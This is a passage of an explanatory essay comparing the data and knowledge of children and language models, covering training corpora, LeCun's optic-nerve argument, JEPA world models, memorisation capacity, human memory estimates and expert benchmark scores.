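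*Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. This is close to the 90,000 years of non-stop reading in the worked example, but it probably measures something else. Ng thinks a child typically hears about 10 million words a year. At that rate, a person would hear 920 billion words in 92,000 years, about the size of a large corpus in 2022. Hearing the 11 trillion words of the worked example would take more than a million years.

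Frank mainly stresses that the amount of language children hear seems to matter little to their basic abilities. A five-year-old who has heard only six million words can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that Frank now says toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while GPT-2 would learn only to produce nonsense from 30 million. GPT-2 is a 2019 design, so its failure doesn't show that every neural network needs more than 30 million words. BabyLM, a contest to train models on 10 or 100 million words, is a better test.

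### Why children might need less

Frank offers three explanations, which could all be true. The first is that evolution prepared children to learn. Babies may be born with some grasp of objects, people and events, or with brains structured to learn about them quickly. A count that starts at birth leaves out this preparation. Ng notes that mammals have existed for about 200 million years and writing for only about 5,500.

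Evolution can't have given children anything like the amount of information in a training corpus. The human genome has about three billion letters, and since each is one of four, the whole sequence fits in less than a gigabyte. Fifteen trillion tokens of English take up about 70 terabytes, nearly 100,000 times as much. So children probably inherit a good way of learning, perhaps with a few basic expectations, rather than a large stock of facts. If so, engineers could in principle build something similar into a machine.

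Frank's second explanation is grounding, meaning that children see, hear, touch, taste and smell the things people talk about. If this is right, children don't learn from less data than models overall, because most of their data isn't language.

The third explanation is that people talk directly to children. Parents use short sentences and a small vocabulary, and they respond to what the child says. A model in its first stage of training gets text that people wrote for one another, and it can't ask them questions. Frank saw some support for this explanation in the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on people's feedback. That support is weak because the feedback came after the model had already learned from hundreds of billions of words. It may explain why ChatGPT was good at conversation, but it doesn't show that conversation reduces the amount of text a learner needs.

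Frank also warned that some of the gap could come from the tests. Researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of help, but expect models to solve hard problems from a written description. In 2023 Frank thought a gap would remain even with matching tests, because adults could pass most of the tests used on models and had heard and read far less language. This argument is weaker now, because no adult can answer questions in nearly every field or work in dozens of languages, as current models do, and a person who wanted to would also have to read much more. A fair comparison would measure how much language a child and a model each need to reach the same level of ability, which can't be found by dividing one's total by the other's.

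### What the corpora contain

The amount of text in a token varies between models. Motif Technologies designed Motif 3's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so that common phrases such as "of the" can become a single token. On a sample of English Wikipedia, its tokens covered 5.68 bytes on average, compared with 4.70 for the tokenizer OpenAI used with GPT-4o. Motif 3's corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens would therefore be about 15.1 trillion GPT-4o tokens if it were all in English. At 0.75 words per token and eight hours of reading a day, the corpus would take 225,000 years to read, or about 270,000 after adjusting for the longer tokens.

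Motif Technologies estimates that Motif 3's corpus would exceed 15 trillion tokens with any of the four rival systems it tested. The estimate is based on samples of English, Korean and mathematics, where Motif's tokens are longest relative to the others. Its tokens are only 4% longer than OpenAI's on code, and shorter than those of three of the four rivals on Chinese, so the true figure could be somewhat below 15 trillion. Either way, the corpus isn't necessarily smaller than one that another developer lists at 14 trillion.

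Much of a training corpus differs from the text Brysbaert's participants read. Hu and colleagues describe Llama 3's corpus as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in languages other than English. People don't read code at 238 words per minute, and it's not obvious what counts as a word in it. Reading the general-knowledge half alone at that speed would take about 140,000 years at eight hours a day.

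The same text can also appear many times. Hundreds of websites may carry one news agency's story, and developers remove many of the copies but not all. They also repeat some sources on purpose. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but through less than half of its largest collection of web pages. It trained on 300 billion tokens in total. The familiar figure for GPT-3, about 500 billion tokens, is the size of the corpus they were drawn from.

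A growing share of training text is generated by models. Web pages are the largest component of Motif Technologies' corpus, but it also includes questions and answers that other models generated. These questions and answers would take a person as long to read as other text of the same length, but they may mostly rephrase what is already in the corpus. About 70% of the corpus comes from collections that Nvidia has released publicly, so other models have probably learned from much of the same text.

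Token counts overstate how much distinct human writing a model has read, because they include duplicates, repeats and machine-written text. Developers rarely publish enough detail to show by how much. But even if three quarters of the 15 trillion tokens were worthless, a person would need 67,000 years to read the rest at eight hours a day. Someone who read for an hour a day for 60 years would get through one word in every 36,000 of the full corpus.

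### How training differs from reading

People choose what to read, skip the dull parts, reread what they didn't follow, and question whether the writer is right. In the first stage of training, a model instead gets whatever text the developers' software supplies. Motif 3 began with stretches of at most about 4,000 tokens, shorter than many book chapters, and later trained on stretches of up to 256,000. It had to predict every token in each stretch, including ones a person would hardly notice, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

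A person can learn something from one sentence and use it in the next conversation, but Motif 3's parameters changed only after the training software had combined the results from a whole batch of text. A batch could contain up to 75 million tokens, or roughly 60 million words, which is as many as a five-year-old in a talkative family has heard. If every batch had been full, the first stage of training would have adjusted the parameters only about 170,000 times.

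Counting parameter updates instead of words makes a model look like a much faster learner than a child, but this comparison is also unfair because each update uses more language than most children encounter before they start school. By the time a child has encountered enough words for one update, the child can already talk, argue and tell jokes.

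## How training text compares with what the senses take in

Frank's suggestion that most of a child's data isn't language is also the basis of LeCun's best-known argument against language models. LeCun says that by the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in at least as many bytes through the eyes as the largest text corpus contains. He concludes that text is too narrow a channel for learning how the world works, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. His argument doesn't require a living body, since he allows in the 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* that a machine could learn from a simulated world.

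### Two versions of the sum

The number of bytes that leave a child's eyes is

$$D = h \times 3{,}600 \times n \times b$$

where h is the number of hours awake, n is the number of nerve fibres from both eyes, and b is the number of bytes each fibre carries per second. Le lists the inputs LeCun first used, which were 16,000 hours, a million fibres per eye and 10 bytes per second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

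LeCun counted the training text as 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. He rounded the child's total to 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, which is 50 times as much.

By 2025 LeCun had changed both numbers. In an interview excerpted by Economist Writing Every Day, he put the optic nerve at about one megabyte per second, or one byte per second per fibre, and the text at 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. With two eyes, the child's total becomes 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about equal to the text. The Next Web reports that he was still using this version of the comparison in July 2026.

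The child no longer had fifty times as much data as the training text, but LeCun drew the same conclusion. The largest disclosed corpus, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, would now make the text slightly larger, at about 1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes (4.7 bytes per token).

LeCun adds that the child takes in as much data in four years as a person could read in 400,000 years. This shows that sight delivers data much faster than reading does. But a model doesn't read at human speed, so the difference is irrelevant to how much it can learn from text.

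### What the optic nerve carries

The best-known measurement comes from *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006). The researchers showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the electrical signals of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. The films imitated the kinds of motion an eye encounters, such as a shift of gaze or a passing object. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds, and they played it 60 to 100 times. Because the film was the same each time, differences in a cell's signal between showings had to be noise. After subtracting the noise, they found that cells carried an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on their type.

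A guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres. Koch and colleagues multiplied the number of cells of each type by the rate at which that type sends information, then added the results to get 875,000 bits per second, or about 1.1 bytes per second per fibre. A human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres, so it would carry about 8.75 million bits per second, roughly the speed of an early Ethernet connection.

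This supports LeCun's later rate. Even that rate may be a little high, because Koch and colleagues counted each cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells carry partly the same information. They also had to assume a rate for about 30% of the fibres, and applying their estimate to humans assumes that human fibres carry about as much information as a guinea pig's.

The earlier rate is close to a theoretical maximum. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that very strong stimulation could make each fibre fire 50 times a second, with about 2 bits per spike, or 12.5 bytes per second. During the natural films, the cell types averaged only 3 to 10 spikes per second. In his first version, LeCun in effect assumed that a child's optic nerves run near full capacity for 16,000 hours.

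The result also depends on where in the visual system one measures the information. LeCun spoke of information that had reached the visual cortex, but much of the signal is lost before it gets there. *The restless brain* puts the flow into the cortex's input layer at about 10,000 bits per second. At that rate, a child would receive about 70 gigabytes by age four, less than a thousandth of LeCun's 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text.

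### How much of it a person uses

Zheng and Meister estimated how much information people's actions carry. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Other tasks range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

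Someone who learned at 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than four gigabytes. The table shows the total for each of these rates over the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake.

| Where the information is counted | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Cone cells of both eyes (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's first rate | 160 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
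| Optic nerves, scaled from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 17.5 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 7 × 10<sup>7</sup> |

The amount in the last row is about the same as the information in 100 million words of English. A corpus of 11 trillion words is more than 100,000 times larger. If the last row were the right measure of what a child learns from, LeCun's comparison would be backwards, and sensory data could not make up for the small amount of language children hear.

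This rate probably isn't the right measure. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it covers only how quickly a person settles the outcome of a task. In typing, it counts pressing a different key but not pressing the same key slightly harder. But a typist also has to learn where the keys are and how hard to press them, and somebody building a robot would want to know that.

Zheng and Meister answered the objection that people learn a lot from the senses without noticing with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Zheng and Meister say that even if the kittens learned the new range perfectly, the kittens acquired only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits.

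This calculation assumes a brain that already sorts edges by angle and only has to adjust one setting. Learning what cups look like or how milk pours may require much more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also notes that other researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits per second. The amount a four-year-old has learned from seeing could plausibly lie anywhere between the last row and the optic-nerve figure. Those differ by a factor of more than a million, so the estimate is too uncertain to settle an argument about language models.

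### Why redundancy can help

Most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to have similar colours, and each moment looks much like the one before. LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but, as Le reports, counts this as an advantage for self-supervised learning. In this kind of training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data from the rest, as language models do with the next token. In a string of random digits, every digit is new information, but a model can learn nothing from the string because no digit helps to predict any other.

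Counting bytes doesn't measure how many useful regularities text or sensory data contains. LeCun is right that a learner needs regularities, but a film of a blank wall is almost perfectly redundant and teaches next to nothing. Text is redundant too, since a computer usually uses eight bits to store an English character that carries about one bit of information.

### Children who can't see

Children born blind get no information through the optic nerve, and they still develop general intelligence. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge in 1711.

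LeCun would probably answer that blind children have other senses, and in the 2024 interview he said that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision. But *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a table by Zimmermann that lists vision at 10 million bits per second and touch at only 1 million, with hearing and smell at 100,000 each and taste at 1,000. By these figures, a child born blind misses almost 90% of sensory data. The remaining senses take in about nine terabytes by age four, less than a tenth of LeCun's text corpus.

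A child born deaf loses only about 1% of the sensory data. Yet deaf children who don't get a sign language early often have lasting difficulties with language, which hinder general learning much more than blindness usually does. The importance of a sense therefore isn't proportional to the number of bytes it carries.

Blind children are still poor evidence that text alone is enough, because they touch and move things, hear what happens, and talk with people. They show that a child can do without the visual input LeCun measured, though they miss some knowledge that depends on sight, such as what colours look like.

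### What text keeps and leaves out

People have already done much of the work of perception by the time they write something down. "The glass rolled off the table and broke" has about 40 characters, or roughly 40 bits of information. During a two-second fall, a witness's optic nerves would carry about 35 million bits. Most of those bits would concern things like the light on the wall, and the writer picked out the glass, the table and what happened.

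A byte of text can therefore teach far more about an event than a byte from the optic nerve. LeCun calls language a "serialized version of our thoughts", and thoughts are already an interpretation of what people see. Yet he compares the two kinds of bytes as if they were interchangeable.

LeCun has a better argument that doesn't depend on bytes. He points out that people can talk at a high level because they share a great deal of low-level experience, and they rarely explain what everyone knows. Hardly anyone writes down how firmly to hold a wet glass. A model may be able to infer some of this from what people do write, such as complaints about slippery glasses, but the text won't always contain enough information. If this is the problem, a corpus ten times larger might not help much, because the new text would leave out many of the same things. Estimates of bandwidth can't show how much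 is missing, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Learning by watching

LeCun wants machines to learn from video and other sensor data until they have what he calls a world model. In a talk at Brown University, he defined this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts what the world will be like afterwards (Brown University, 2026). A robot could use such a model to compare several actions before trying one.

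Predicting video is harder than predicting text. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody has a good way of doing that for every possible picture. When a camera pans across a room, no model can predict the exact pattern of a carpet that hasn't come into view, so a model that has to predict every pixel tends to produce a blurry image.

LeCun's answer, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses the current list and the action to predict the next list. In a simple version, training reduces the penalty

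$$\left\lVert P(E(x_t), a_t) - E(x_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

where x<sub>t</sub> is the current frame, a<sub>t</sub> is the action, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. Because the model never has to redraw the frame, the encoder can drop the carpet's pattern and keep the position of a ball.

The encoder can also turn every frame into the same list, in which case the prediction is always right but the model has learned nothing. Developers call this collapse. One remedy is to add a second penalty that forces the lists to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

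Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, shows that the approach can work on real robots. According to the paper's summary, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, the model was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. Robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up objects and place them to match a picture of the goal, although the model had no training data from those robots.

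V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, but it plainly didn't understand the world 60 times as well. This may be because children choose where to look and what to touch. LeCun can't easily use this explanation, because he thinks babies learn mostly by observing. He could say that the learning method still needs work, but that would mean the amount of video isn't the main obstacle.

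### What AMI has shown

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product within a few months.

The same month, LeCun and researchers at several institutions published LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that learns directly from pixels. According to Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU*, it has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics processor in a few hours, and reduces each frame to 192 numbers. The model succeeded in 86% to 96% of attempts at tasks such as pushing a block into position, and planned a task in about one second, compared with 47 for an earlier model. The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網 reports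 in *楊立昆對了？* that the model could also detect physically impossible events, such as an object jumping to another place. But it could plan only about five steps ahead, and the researchers tested it only in simulation.

Later work suggests that these results are fragile. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports tests of a modified LeWorldModel. With a larger encoder and the same number of passes through the data, the modified model succeeded in only about 3% of trials, though longer training might improve this. On a task with a single cube, the original model succeeded in 4 of 50 trials and the modified one in 3, which may be due to the low resolution of the cube images.

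In May 2026, LeCun, David Klindt and Randall Balestriero proved that one kind of JEPA can recover the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed, apart from a rotation of the numbers, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof*. The proof requires those variables to follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data to cover the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the model recovered the joint angles almost perfectly from evenly spread positions (an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from goal-directed movements. A child reaching for toys collects data more like the goal-directed kind, so the proof doesn't explain how children learn from what they see.

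LeCun told an audience in July that AMI's own video models could already spot impossible events. Outsiders have little other evidence to judge by. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a September TechCrunch report, describes AMI as secretive about its progress. The public results so far cover narrow tasks, and none comes close to what a four-year-old can do.

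### Using the same method on text

Some of the latest evidence against the idea that text is too narrow comes from LeCun's own research. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), LeCun examined whether models that learn from text and models that learn from images come to represent the world in the same way. Roughly, this means that if an image model treats two pictures as similar, a text model treats their descriptions as similar too.

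The paper proves that separate JEPAs will agree, again apart from a rotation, if each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene, such as two captions for one photograph. Next-token prediction instead pairs parts of one document, which may be about different things. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed more closely with image models than any language model in the comparison did, including one with 72 billion. On the same text, training with pairs from one scene needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement.

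Text contained enough information for a small model to learn a lot about which pictures resemble each other, but next-token prediction extracted it inefficiently. The model did get some help from vision, because people wrote the captions about pictures and the training data recorded which captions belonged together. Knowing which pictures resemble each other is also very different from knowing how firmly to hold a wet glass.

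## How a model's knowledge compares with a person's

Token and byte counts measure how much a learner takes in, but models and people both lose much of it. Comparing their knowledge requires looking at how much they retain and whether they can use it.

### How much a model can store

It's hard to measure a model's memory with ordinary text, because the model may have worked out part of a correct answer rather than remembered it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing up to 20 million people. A program picked each person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, then described the person in six sentences. There were 67,200 possible dates of birth, so each date carries log<sub>2</sub>(67,200) bits, or about 16. Everything about a person except the name comes to about 48 bits, although the six sentences take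 up more than 2,600 bits as plain text.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on these biographies from scratch and measured how well the models predicted the details. From this they calculated that a model must have stored at least about 2 bits per parameter. The result hardly changed with the model's size or design, provided that each fact came up about 1,000 times in training. Rounding every parameter to 8 bits didn't lower this figure, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, such as when someone was born, rather than only recite the biographies.

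Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (This is John Morris, not the Morris of Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI".) They used strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a string 704. Because the strings follow no pattern, a model can predict them only by memorising them, and the number of bits it has memorised is

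$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( 704 + \log_2 p(x_i) \right)$$

where N is the number of strings and p(x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the model gives to string i. An untrained model gives each string a probability of about 2<sup>−704</sup>, so M is about zero. If training raises the probability of a string to 2<sup>−100</sup>, the model has memorised 604 of its 704 bits. As the researchers added strings, M rose until it reached about 3.6 bits per parameter and then levelled off.

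The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. The models in these experiments were also small, and those in which John Morris and colleagues measured capacity had at most 20 million parameters. Any figure for a model with a trillion parameters is an extrapolation and could easily be several times too high or too low.

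A model must lose most of the wording it trains on. At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold 250 gigabytes, while the 15-trillion-token corpus from the reading-time example takes up about 70 terabytes, 280 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the loss, because text can be compressed. Ideal compression, at about one bit per character, would shrink the corpus to about 9 terabytes, but the model would still have room for less than 3% of it, or about 5% at 3.6 bits per parameter. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, which would give it room for about 700 gigabytes at 2 bits each.

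A model needs much less room to store facts than to store the wording of text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. Storing large numbers of obscure facts would still take a lot of room. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising everything in Wikidata, a huge public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

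A model can also save space by learning general patterns, since a model that can multiply doesn't have to store the answer to every multiplication. When John Morris and colleagues trained small models on web pages, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With still more text, they retained less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones.

The researchers also gave models the first half of 64-token passages and checked whether the models could complete the passages word for word. Models trained on enough text succeeded about as often with passages they had never seen as with passages from their training data, so reproducing a passage doesn't prove that a model memorised it. But the researchers had carefully removed duplicates from the training data. A real corpus may contain a famous speech thousands of times, and a model could well memorise it.

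### How much a person remembers

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult retains around 10<sup>9</sup> bits from a lifetime of experience. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. In experiments by Landauer and others, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short pieces of music. Minutes to days later, they took tests that even a vague memory would help with, such as multiple-choice questions. The researchers often gave the same test to people who hadn't seen the material, to find out how many answers a sensible person could guess.

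Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they spent studying and got about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. That's a fifth of the rate Zheng and Meister estimated for human actions. A person who learned at this rate for 16 hours a day over 70 years would collect about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits, or 370 megabytes, before accounting for forgetting. Landauer reached similar totals by other methods, including counting the words that Stanford students knew.

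By these figures, a model with a trillion parameters can store about 2,000 times as much as a person remembers. But this compares a model's capacity with the contents of a person's memory. Landauer drew that distinction in the title of his reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The brain's capacity could be far larger than what a person remembers. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) puts the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at roughly 10<sup>14</sup>, and adds that other parts of the brain might store much more. If every synapse held one bit, a brain could store about 50 times as much as the model.

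The smallest number in the table below is an estimate of how much information an adult has to learn to know English, from *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). Most of that information is word meanings, and very little is grammar.

| What the estimate counts | Bits |
|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10<sup>7</sup> |
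| What a person remembers from a lifetime (Landauer) | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Capacity of a trillion-parameter model at 2 bits each (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Capacity of a brain at one bit per synapse | 10<sup>14</sup> |

Merkle points out that Landauer's estimate also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, which must take up some room in the brain.

Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than it needs to store them, about 100,000 times as much if each synapse holds one bit. A model that stores 2 bits in a 16-bit parameter has only eight times as much as it needs, so if Landauer was right, a model filled with facts should be less flexible than a person. The models that answered questions about invented people are mild evidence against this, but looking up a birthday doesn't take much flexibility.

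### Knowledge per connection

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks models know far more than people despite having far fewer connections. A parameter in a neural network is roughly the strength of a connection. Fortune (2023) reports that Hinton compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with the 500 billion to a trillion in the technology behind ChatGPT, and said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of his views, gives the figure as "thousands of times more". In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he inferred that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

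Hinton doesn't say how to count what someone knows, but the ratio of 2,000 between a model's capacity and Landauer's estimate makes "thousands" a reasonable guess. The inference that models have a better way of learning is weaker. Many of the brain's connections help people to see, walk and keep their balance, so they can't all count as storage for facts. The 15-trillion-token corpus also contains about 28,000 times as many words as a well-read 20-year-old has encountered. Models may store more knowledge in each connection, but if a model knows 2,000 times as much as the person, it has learned less from each word.

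Hinton attributes how much models learn to the way their copies share knowledge. A sentence carries only about 100 bits, according to TeamDay, so people pass on knowledge slowly. Copies of a model can each train on different text and then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their parameters, which can amount to trillions of bits. This explains how one model can learn from more text than any person could read, though it doesn't make the model learn more from any given page.

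### Scores on expert questions

Estimates of capacity can't show what a particular model knows, so researchers also test models with questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from more than 1,000 contributors, in dozens of subjects ranging from mathematics to the humanities. AA-Omniscience, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and business. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* reports that the original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which a language model wrote from academic and industry sources. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy.

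The table gives the top scores listed in October and November 2026 by Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Test | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3% | PhD experts, 65%; skilled non-experts with web access, 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Claude Fable 5.2, 74.2% | No direct measurement |
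| AA-Omniscience v1.1, share correct | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | None given |

Models have clearly overtaken individual experts on GPQA. Their lead is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because the human scores come from a larger set of questions. The 198 questions the models answered were chosen partly because experts had answered them correctly, so experts should score above 65% on those. Still, a model score of 96.3% leaves experts little room to do better.

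Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen fast. OpenAI's o1, the best model when the exam launched in early 2025, scored 8.3%, and the record was 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. The latest score of 74.2% doesn't measure memory alone, because the model could use tools. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed a top score of 55.5% for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, on the 2,158 questions without images.

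Live Science also says that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which would put them ahead of every model. But IntuitionLabs notes that the study describing the exam gives no directly measured overall human score. The answer key isn't fully reliable either. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a corrected version of the exam, produced after other researchers had found faulty questions. An expert who knew the right answer to a faulty question could lose marks for it. So it isn't clear whether a panel of specialists would beat 74.2%. A single specialist almost certainly wouldn't, since most of the exam would be outside their field.

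### Rare facts and confident mistakes

A model's knowledge is uneven because some facts appear in its training data more often than others. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Common Crawl might present the capital of the United States a million times. The name of a village's mayor in 1950 might appear twice. Their models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when trained on each invented fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times.

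Junk text makes this much worse. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as many tokens of junk. When each useful fact came up 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they had without the junk. At 1,000 times per fact, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Starting every useful passage with a special marker, like the site name on a web page, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. The models had learned, without being told, that the marked passages were worth remembering.

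A model that has only half learned a date of birth still predicts that a date should come next. It spreads probability over many dates, and the software picks one, which reads as fluently as a date the model has learned well. Many tests make this problem worse by counting only correct answers. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero on such a test, so a model that always guesses will do at least as well as one that leaves questions unanswered when it is unsure.

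Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly but had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but someone who can't check the answers might prefer Gemini.

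A low hallucination rate isn't impressive by itself, because a model can get one by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if that is most of them. In September, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, the best score was 54, on a version without the easiest questions. Floridi and colleagues consider hallucinations inevitable for a system that has no contact with the world. Some may always remain, but models have become much better at declining to answer even though they still have no bodies.

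According to TeamDay's summary, Hinton prefers to call these errors confabulations because people make them too. His example is John Dean, a Watergate witness who tried to tell the truth and got the gist right but described meetings that had never happened. The comparison is fair to how memory works, since neither people nor models look up a stored recording, but it is less convincing as a defence of the models. Most people asked about an obscure tax rule know that they don't know it, and it would be useful to give people AA-Omniscience to see how often they bluff.

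### Which person to compare with a model

Chen and colleagues compare models with one ordinary person. Models have far more knowledge from books than that person does. Even skilled non-experts scored only 34% on GPQA, a test with four answer choices per question, where guessing would give 25%.

Comparing a model with one expert in each field is much more demanding. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to ask a model or a specialist, and the answer varies by subject. Models beat scientists on GPQA, but the best one misses about a third of the questions in AA-Omniscience. Nobody has reported how specialists would do on those questions. The comparison seems too strict as a threshold for AGI, since it would require a machine to know as much as a university's entire faculty.

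Comparing a model with a person who has a library or a web browser better reflects how people work, since doctors and lawyers look things up all the time. Searching hardly helped people on GPQA, but its questions were written to be hard to answer that way, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions. AA-Omniscience's questions come from published sources, and a patient person with a search engine could probably answer many of them. Models can search too, and if both have access to the same sources, knowing a fact by heart mostly saves time. Knowing what to look for and being able to tell a good source from a bad one matter more.

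These comparisons leave out what people know but nobody has written down. Landauer's participants remembered pictures and tunes as well as text, and much of what people remember is faces, rooms and conversations. A person's billion bits therefore include things that are missing from a model's two trillion. A model may contain more information about tax law than any accountant has, but not which of the accountant's clients always pays late, unless somebody supplies that information.

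## Whether broad knowledge amounts to general intelligence

Models now beat experts on some exams in the experts' own subjects. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks such results are weak evidence of intelligence. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports his view that existing tests measure knowledge more than reasoning, so models trained on vast amounts of text find them comparatively easy. A student who has memorised thousands of past exam questions may likewise do well on the next exam but struggle with unfamiliar questions. The objection applies whether or not a system has a body, since a robot that had memorised its tasks would have the same weakness.

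### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and some other details, his formula is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

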